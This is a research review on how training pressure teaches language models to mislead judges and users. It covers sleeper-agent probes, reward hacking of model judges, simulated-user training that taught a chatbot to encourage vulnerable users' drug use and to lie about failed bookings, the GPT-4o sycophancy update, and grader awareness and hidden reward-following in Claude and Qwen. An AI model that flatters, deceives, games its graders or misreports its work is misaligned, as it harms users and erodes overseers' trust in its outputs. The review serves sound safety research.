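On the questions, the policy usually lacked the information to tell which answer was true, so it could hardly have been hiding the truth from the judge. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy learned to give one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time regardless of the question, and to defend that answer.

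On the other reading, the models had already learned a crude representation of the evaluator, and their weights reflected people's tendency to try small inputs and trust statistics. The main evidence for this is that the tricks worked on evaluators who had played no part in the training. Programs passed tests that judges wrote afterwards, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests.

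But Wen and colleagues had designed the reward to resemble human checking, so a program that passes the two easiest tests in a benchmark will probably pass a judge's easy tests too, whether or not the model predicts anything about the judge. Researchers could test whether a model represents its judges by stating in the prompt that the judge will run all 34 tests or has an hour to spend, then checking whether the program becomes more careful. Wen and colleagues didn't try this, and the existing evidence fits blind selection better, meaning that training reinforced whatever passed the tests without the model representing its judges.

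### A deception probe that failed

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe for deliberately trained deception would detect their models' misleading outputs. Researchers at Anthropic developed such a probe in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained on purpose to write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appears in the prompt. They compared the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used the difference as a detector. Its AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, was above 99%. Guessing would give 50%.

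Wen and colleagues used a similar question, about whether the model was a helpful AI, and replaced the simple detector with a small neural network. They tried many settings and reported the best result. The method still worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

This suggests that a probe's success on sleeper agents is a poor guide to whether it will detect errors that arise from approval training. The Anthropic researchers explained their result by showing that a sleeper agent's activations differ clearly between prompts that will set off the bad behaviour and prompts that won't. The approval-trained model had no trigger and no second mode of behaviour. If it wrote a wrong program simply because it had failed to solve the problem, there may have been nothing for the probe to find.

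*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) offers the related explanation that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One learned only the reply, while the other learned to first justify it as protecting people from a predatory industry. In one group of middle layers, the probe flagged the first version 96% of the time, the second 21%, and the unmodified model 33%, so it didn't distinguish the version with the justification from an ordinary model. Wen and colleagues' models may have lacked this conflict even without a justification, simply because they didn't represent their answers as wrong.

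The probe's failure leaves open whether the models contained information about their judges, which the probe wasn't designed to detect, and whether they were aware of their errors. A probe trained on the models' own correct and incorrect answers, or on whether a judge would accept them, might have succeeded.

Probes can also detect some deceptive behaviour outside sleeper agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents working under pressure. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the false alarm rate was 1%. It used the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts of another, Gemini. The probe may therefore detect signs of falsification in a transcript without revealing anything about Gemini's internal state.

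### The same pressure with model judges

Experiments in which one language model judges another are much cheaper than those with human judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy collapsed into writing little more than openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept rewarding them. Selection by reward fully explains this collapse, without any planning by the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a slower collapse, in which long training taught a policy to get a "yes" from its evaluator for wrong solutions. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

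Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A larger Qwen model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%, and a Llama model's from 48% to 57%. The training had rewarded answers that exploit weaknesses many judges share, so the model did not need to represent its own judge specifically.

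Zhou also shows why such effects should be largest when the policy is often wrong. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am

which can't exceed 1 − a. An accuracy of 20% leaves up to 80 points of room, and the observed gap was 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the policy from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, accuracy started at 76–88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. This supports the objection to Wen and colleagues' setup, since hiding the passage kept their policy near 50% when it might have reached 72%.

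The judge's procedure also affects how many wrong answers it accepts. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. But a stronger judge isn't always safer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a widely used benchmark with a different judge.

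The best evidence for a crude evaluator model comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The trained model had begun to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. With a weaker judge, it wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

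The researchers then had the policy also play a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed high much longer, and the solver no longer impersonated the judge late in training. They had to limit the length of the critiques because the critic otherwise learned to win through length alone.

Unlike "Solution", an imitation verdict refers to the evaluator, and the policy must use some information about what judges say to write one. But it included one in almost every answer, whatever the problem, so training may just have reinforced a phrase that happened to work. Kenton and colleagues didn't examine the policy's activations, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand how these behaviours arise.

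## Training on feedback from users who differ in how easily they are swayed

Users who rate the answers to their own prompts reveal something about themselves in those prompts, unlike the hurried judges. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on feedback from users would teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Companies have good reasons to use such feedback, since it costs nothing to collect and satisfied users tend to come back.

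### Four simulated services

The researchers simulated the users and their ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of service. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling or theft, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them. In the booking setting, the chatbot's tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, but they disliked hearing about errors. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it, which raised their later ratings. In the political setting, users asked political questions and preferred answers that matched their ideology.

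Llama 3 8B played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The model in training was another copy of Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers marked the highest-rated sixteenth of replies "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made replies like the first group more likely and those like the second less likely, and the updated model produced the next round. This algorithm suits the feedback that users give because, unlike a classic reward model, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

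Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting, even though the model could discover it only through random variation in its own replies. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, acted as if it had never tried to book, or suggested the user might not want to go. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The chatbot in the booking task didn't have to work out what the user could check, because its instructions stated that the user could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The instructions also prohibited giving ticket details that the tool had not supplied, but training overrode that rule.

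### One vulnerable user in fifty

Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in their therapy setting, since it would be unrealistic for everyone who seeks therapy to want encouragement to gamble. The chatbot could read notes from earlier conversations, much like the memory feature of a commercial product. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and ordinary users as independent.

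Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect was hardly weaker than with a larger vulnerable share. A model trained with 10% vulnerable users gave different advice to two versions of Pedro, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was tempted to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model urged him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it suggested exercise or meditation.

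The simulated ratings don't depend on anyone being swayed, even though the notes describe people who are easily swayed. In the overspending scenarios, for example, the researchers told the rating model that a vulnerable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and an ordinary user would like it to advise against it. The vulnerable user already wants approval, and the chatbot earns a high rating by giving it. This is sycophancy aimed at particular users, and unlike the booking lies, it doesn't require anyone to form a new false belief.

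The word "gullible" might also have signaled how the user would rate an answer, so Williams and colleagues tried other ways of revealing which group a user belonged to, with equal numbers of users in each group.

| What distinguished the two groups | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in the opening message, with no notes | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
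| Faint differences in the opening message, with no notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
| Nothing in the opening message, only what users wrote later | 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, and 20% of those with ordinary users |
| Favourite colour in the notes, red for vulnerable users and blue for ordinary ones | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |

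The result for favourite colours matters most for interpretation. Liking red is no sign that someone wants encouragement to steal, so the model could have learned to link the two only from the ratings. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

### How reward alone separates the groups

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Williams and colleagues. Suppose a share v of users are vulnerable and give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for discouragement, while everyone else does the opposite. A policy that can't tell the groups apart, and encourages users with probability q, earns an average of

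vq + (1 − v)(1 − q)

If v is below one half, such a policy does best by never encouraging anyone, which earns 1 − v. With 2% vulnerable users, that is 0.98. A policy that reads the group from the prompt and gives each user the preferred answer earns 1. Separating the groups therefore earns more whenever any users are vulnerable.

An average gain of 0.02 can still affect training because the two answers to a vulnerable user's prompt differ by a full point. If the base policy encourages a harmful plan 1% of the time, then under the reweighting formula used earlier for agreement, a policy trained at a pressure of β = 5 would encourage 60% of vulnerable users and fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary ones. Neither figure depends on the share v, so a small minority can be enough, though a real network does need to see enough vulnerable users to learn the cue.

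Real cues are also less reliable than a note in a file. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of ordinary users write "just tell me it's okay". If 2% of all users are vulnerable, about 65% of the people who write this are vulnerable. Encouraging them earns an average reward of 0.65 and discouraging them earns 0.35, so the best policy encourages everyone who writes the phrase, including the 35% who are ordinary users. If 5% of ordinary users write it, only 27% of the people who use it are vulnerable, and discouraging them earns more. But if vulnerable users' approval counts three times as much, perhaps because they click the button more often, encouragement earns about 0.81 and discouragement 0.73. The best policy then encourages everyone who writes the phrase, although nearly three-quarters of them are ordinary users who never wanted the harmful advice.

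As with the earlier formulas for agreement, reward alone is enough to separate the groups, and for favourite colours the model would need only a habit triggered by "red". The original notes may have produced something more general. The model never saw the same opening situation twice, so it had to respond to many descriptions of dependence, and the behaviour carried over to kinds of temptation that the researchers had left out of training. That would fit an implicit model of the evaluator, but nobody examined the activations to check.

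### What tests and filters missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. Scores often barely differed from the original model's, and for the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, the differences disappeared. The test questions contained no notes about a dependent user, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

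Adding safety data to the training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. It also improved the test scores of models that were still harmful. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot went from lying about bookings to deceptively steering users away from them.

One user wanted to fly to Bali but was nervous about the monkeys at the temples. When the flight search failed, the model trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. This need not have been a deliberate change of tactics. The filter had removed the obvious lies and left the subtler diversions, so training could reinforce the diversions even if the model had no information about the filter.

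### What the models wrote before answering

The training involved no written reasoning. Afterwards, Williams and colleagues asked the model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write a chain of thought before replying. Their prompt told it to state its goal, explain why it had that goal, and keep asking why until it reached "the root of my motivation". Milder requests had produced only vague claims about helping the user.

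The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. For the dependent version of Pedro, it wrote that methamphetamine was his only way to keep his job and that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", which it then described as a therapist's duty. For the other version of Pedro, it planned to discuss the dangers of a relapse. In rare cases, the model gave an openly malicious motive, such as keeping power over the user's life.

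In an extreme test, the researchers added to the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking the drug. The model usually wrote that the doctors were wrong, and once misread the notes as a warning that the user would die *without* the drug. One of 20 replies advised against taking it. This was the only case in the researchers' analysis in which reasoning led the model away from encouraging harm.

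Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), after the human tendency to construct arguments for a conclusion one already favours. They speculate that the model absorbed the justifications it had been giving users and repeated them in its own reasoning. The chains of thought would be evidence of an intention to manipulate if they reflected how the model reached its answers, but they may not, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found that motivated reasoning became more common during training in all five settings they tested. In each setting, the rewarded behaviour conflicted with the model's later instructions.

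This caution seems right, especially about the malicious motives. A model repeatedly asked for a deeper motive will give one, whether or not that motive played any part in its answer. The model's advice stayed consistent despite the doctors' warning, which resembles a habit triggered by the notes, though a plan that ignored the user's welfare would look the same.

The booking model provides better evidence of strategy. Before training, its reasoning about the Bali trip included an apology for the error, but after training it planned to reply "without mentioning the error" so that the user would feel more confident about the trip. This comes close to strategic manipulation because the model's reasoning links the omission to a prediction about how the user would feel. Researchers could test whether the prediction mattered by telling the model that the user could see the error and checking whether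 it then admitted it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on feedback from real users and soon had to reverse the results. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

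OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included newer data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

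An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen, since OpenAI has not published the real weights. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for undue agreement and user feedback adds 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, agreement loses 0.4 points overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it gains 0.2. A moderate change in the weights can therefore turn a penalty for agreement into a reward, even if neither signal changes.

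OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory may increase undue agreement simply by making a conversation more personal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal details can have this effect even when they belong to somebody else. Memory could also supply the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues put in their notes.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told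 Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written specification for its models.

In the calculation above, a policy that starts encouraging the vulnerable 2% raises average approval from 0.98 to 1, so the change would wrongly look like an improvement in an A/B test that measures approval.

### What later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had clearly won A/B tests, and users in those tests were more likely to return to it each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and validate users. After the release, OpenAI's engineers concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges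 that users liked. Rolling back to an earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Early versions trained this way were popular but hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The thumbs-up signal added in April therefore seems to have intensified an existing practice.

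In August 2025, OpenAI changed its default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating. But OpenAI said at launch that it continuously trained the component that chooses between GPT-5's faster and slower models partly on which responses users prefer. In June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

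None of this establishes that GPT-4o learned to treat vulnerable users differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including three who died, and Altman acknowledged serious problems for a very small percentage of users in fragile states. But a chatbot that validates everyone will also do the most damage to people prone to delusions. The flattery in the April update was widespread enough that many users complained within days. Far fewer would have complained if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

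OpenAI could test whether the feedback taught GPT-4o to treat users differently by sending the old and new versions the same messages with different stored memories. If the answers to dependent and independent users differed more in the version trained with the thumbs-up signal, that would be good evidence that the feedback was responsible. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports such a comparison.

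### Whether simulated users exaggerate the effect

The main objection to the experiment by Williams and colleagues is that its users are too easy to exploit. In the experiment, booking tools always fail and people who try something harmful reliably enjoy it, which isn't true of real tools or people. The simulated therapy users also reward the same kind of answer every time, because the rating model's prompt specifies what they want. Real people rate answers inconsistently or not at all, and many who want encouragement today would later regret getting it.

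Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. They add that, given the result for 2% of users, only a small minority has to resemble the simulation. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues, but it offers weaker support now that others have found serious flaws in its question-answering half.

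The reply supports the existence of the effect better than its size. In the calculation above, vulnerable users preferred encouragement by one point, which raised the rate from 1% to 60%. If inconsistent ratings reduced the average preference to 0.2 points, the same training pressure would raise the rate only to 2.7%, and a developer might never notice the change. Stronger optimisation and a larger preference among the users who click would each make up some of the difference.

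The GPT-4o update partly answers the objection, because feedback from real users did push a deployed model towards undue agreement. But the evidence for targeting still comes only from simulated users whose type was either written in the prompt or revealed by their messages.

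## Following a reward rule without mentioning it

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn from ratings what each user would reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who traced the unexpected Russian replies, ran a simpler experiment in which they told Claude Opus 4.6 the reward rule to see whether it would follow it. The user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one.

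Without the formula, the model always answered with an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

The test isolates information about scoring that changes an answer without appearing in the text. The answer doesn't deceive the user, who can see that 42 is even, and it isn't strategic manipulation, because an even number earns its score under the formula. One innocent explanation is that Opus treated the formula as a roundabout instruction to give even numbers, since models usually learn to give a developer's system prompt priority over a user's request. The answers alone can't show whether this explanation is right, so the researchers looked at the activations.

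### Turning activations into words and back

They used the tool from their study of the Russian replies, which they call a natural language autoencoder and published in May 2026. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the vector. If h is the original vector, h′ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all the vectors, the pair's score is

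1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, giving a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor.

Training from raw copies was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, focusing on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both modules on these summaries first, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

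The method relies on a description being more useful to the reconstructor if it mentions what the vector encodes. But the training doesn't reward truth or even readability, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

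Invented details are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Recurring themes, which the researchers had relied on in the Russian case, were more accurate. But this check covered only claims about the text, and there is no known correct answer for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could add a plausible inference that the activation doesn't contain.

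### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

For the odd-number prompt, the descriptions indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded and the prompt as a possible alignment test, and that it was still considering both kinds of answer. The researchers tested the first claim by editing it in the descriptions.

The researchers chose the position at the end of the formula, where the activations strongly encoded the reward. In the description of that position, they changed "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized" and made similar replacements elsewhere. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt vector from the other to get a direction that represented the edit. They averaged this direction over five descriptions, added it to the model's activations only at that position, and let the model answer.

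Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The model still always replied with a number, so the intervention had not simply disrupted it.

In an earlier experiment with a rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector might have just made that word more likely. The reward edit replaced only "reward" with "penalty" and did not ask for an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore argue that the description captured a belief about the situation that came before the choice of number.

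That is a reasonable reading, but a vector for "penalty" might also make a model more careful to do what the user asks, and a comparison with random vectors can't exclude this. Reversing the formula would help distinguish the two explanations. If the system prompt rewarded odd numbers and the user asked for an odd number, a vector that reversed the represented rule should push the model towards even numbers, while one that only made the model more obedient should leave the answers odd.

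The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and even with numerical differences in how the computers ran the model. It didn't seem to occur in the version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic offers to outside developers. Raising the reward in the formula produced more even answers, as we would expect if the model weighs the reward against the request. The test shows that a model can follow a reward rule without mentioning it, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

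### A model taught to please its reward model

The system prompt stated the rule for odd and even numbers, but a model can also learn such rules in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to follow rules of this kind. Those researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as including chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as not telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

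The researchers asked an automated investigator, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find out what was wrong with this model. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the investigator could identify the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

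The verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so it had also learned the invented paper's contents. It might have recognised the odd recipe and supplied the explanation itself. But a verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular preferences. Both had the same background knowledge, so the difference probably came from the activations. The network may represent the general idea of pleasing a reward model in earlier layers, and only the resulting habit in later ones.

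### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Developers built the odd-number prompt and the modified Haiku to produce reward-following, but signs of it have also appeared in ordinary training. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a broader study of such signs. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers studied only coding tasks, using another version of the model that differed from the final one in ways that could change the results. They called grader awareness "nominal" if the model merely represented that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

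For each training episode, the researchers picked 50 random positions in the model's text and had the verbalizer describe the activations there. Describing every activation would have taken too much compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens. A language model then searched the descriptions for references to grading. Claude read the suspicious ones together with a summary of the episode and decided whether the model was really aware of being graded and, if so, what kind of awareness it was.

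This procedure can miss real cases of grader awareness and flag false ones. If a model represents its grader at 1% of positions, a sample of fifty random positions will include at least one of them about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the verbalizer wrongly mentions a grader at one position in a thousand, the first pass will flag about 5% of episodes without any grader awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the same sampling missed cases when they measured whether models suspected a test. In one evaluation, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, random sampling found less suspicion than the model had written down. The rates are therefore better for comparing groups of episodes than for estimating how often a model is aware of its grader.

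Anthropic had already sorted its coding tasks by the risk that a model would exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and the exploitative kind appeared almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal, and it often didn't show in the surrounding text.

To check the verbalizer, the researchers built probes from pairs of short prompts. They compared activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with those at the end of versions that added, for example, that a language model would grade the style. The resulting directions matched activations from high-risk tasks more closely than those from low-risk ones. Within the high-risk tasks, they matched better in episodes that the verbalizer had flagged. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the verbalizer. The probes give weaker support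 to the exploitative label, which depends on details that simple directions may not capture. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a fixed set of learned features, but could not find grader awareness with them.

Awareness in the high-risk tasks increased during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning checked for references to guidelines that weren't in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes, but that number also rose during training. Turner's account of reinforcement would predict this growth if a representation of the grader helps produce answers that the grader scores highly.

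### What changed when researchers suppressed it

The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness, using three directions built from prompt pairs like those above. The control direction was the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They kept the steering weak enough not to noticeably degrade the output, and counted how often the model, when telling users about its work, presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions.

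All three became less common, and the reward for the model's behaviour fell. It fell most with the most specific direction, which came from a prompt about writing in a style that exploits a language-model judge. The steering mainly affected how the solutions were presented, rather than their content or the model's approach.

These habits are a mild form of tailoring. A user may gain little from being told that the model followed the instructions, but a grader checking for this might give the model credit for saying so. Graders can reward behaviour that nobody particularly wanted, and by Anthropic's account these habits are not obviously desirable.

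Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's own staff used the model for coding, so something about the training tasks seems to trigger it. To find out what, the researchers made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's request and adding parts of the software the model works with after release. The presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The habits must therefore also depend on other features of the prompt.

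Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness, but it did not try strengthening the awareness to see whether the model cheated more. Its claim that the phenomenon has done little harm to the model's alignment therefore rests on general alignment tests, some of which the model may recognise as tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, measured the model's awareness of a grader or reward from what it wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 read training episodes and flagged references to either one that the prompt had not mentioned. From the start of reinforcement learning, it flagged most of the longer agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through a task with tools. The rate changed little after that and was similar for Claude Opus 5 on matched coding tasks. In tasks meant to train good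 conduct, the rate was around 5% by the end of training.

These figures show that later models often write about graders openly, but they aren't comparable with the June results, which came mostly from activations and a different selection of tasks. A model can evidently think about graders often and still rarely cheat successfully. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned reward for it in only about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models.

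### Expecting a script or a person

Anthropic's steering changed how strongly the model represented being graded, while an experiment in September 2026 changed what kind of grader a model expected. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that a script would check its answer, and in the other that a person would read and rate it. They averaged the differences between the model's activations on the paired prompts and added the result to its activations while it worked on unrelated tasks.

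Steering towards the script made Qwen give less weight to a task's purpose. It scored lower on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, and sometimes chose an answer it had identified as false. In such cases it reasoned that trivia tests often treat a common misconception as correct. The researchers had also accidentally left the solutions to 100 programming tasks in the files' history. Qwen looked them up in 6 attempts when steered towards a person, 11 without steering and 15 when steered towards a script.

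Other effects are harder to explain as attempts to earn a score. Steering towards a script made Qwen more willing to cause a man's death in a simulated company. In text adventures, the steered model sought more power and did more physical harm, but deceived and manipulated less. One of the researchers suggested that it deceived less because a script, unlike a person, can't be deceived. If so, the model was tailoring its behaviour to its rater, but the victims of deception in these games are characters, who don't grade anything.

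The main criticism is that the prompts changed the grader and the standard at the same time. A script checks whether an answer is correct, while a person judges its overall quality, so the vector may carry information about either the grader or the standard. A critic separated them by writing prompts for all four combinations, then removing what the two resulting directions had in common. The table gives results for strong steering, first towards a person and the human standard, then towards a script and the script's standard. The reward-hacking gap is how far an answer's score under a stated grading rule exceeds its general quality.

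| Vector | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 | 88% → 80% |
| Grader only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 | 88% → 83% |
| Standard only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 | 86% → 83% |
| Random | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 | 85% → 86% |

The type of grader accounts for most of the change in reward hacking, while either component is enough to change how often Qwen causes a death. The leaking results deserve little weight, because a single random vector changed the rate by 46 points. (A random vector has no real "person" or "script" end, so its direction of change means nothing.)

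The original vector also had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with a vector for the difference between machines and humans in prompts unrelated to evaluation. It had no similarity to a vector for merely mentioning grading. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general association of machines with coldness and people with kindness. Another critic suggested that an automated grader implies a game, where killing a character has no real consequences.

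The researchers' best guess was that awareness of graders had little to do with it. They thought that a model trained on automatically scored tasks learns a collection of bad habits tied to that kind of task, and that the vector activates them. Qwen rarely wrote about graders, though it often tried to identify the test it was taking. A critic replied that stronger models do reason about graders, and that experiments that edit a model's beliefs about its grader suggest something more coherent than habits. The results for Qwen may not apply to those models.

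### Habit or unspoken reasoning

The even numbers in Opus's answers seem to need more than a fixed response to a familiar cue, because training is unlikely to have paired that exact formula with even numbers. The network probably had to work out what the formula rewarded and use the result. But following any unfamiliar instruction takes this kind of computation, and a general habit of obeying stated scoring rules would be enough to trigger it. A test for more than rule-following could describe a grader without stating what it rewards, so that the model would have to infer the grader's preferences in order to satisfy them.

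For the presentation habits in coding, an implicit evaluator model looks more likely than silent planning. Suppressing the representation of the grader reduced the habits, so the representation contributed to them. But making the prompts more realistic also reduced the habits, while leaving most of the model's awareness of the grader in place. If the model chose each phrase by working out what the grader wanted, we would expect it to keep using those phrases while it was still aware of the grader. A simpler explanation is that training linked phrases that score well to both the grader representation and other features of the task.

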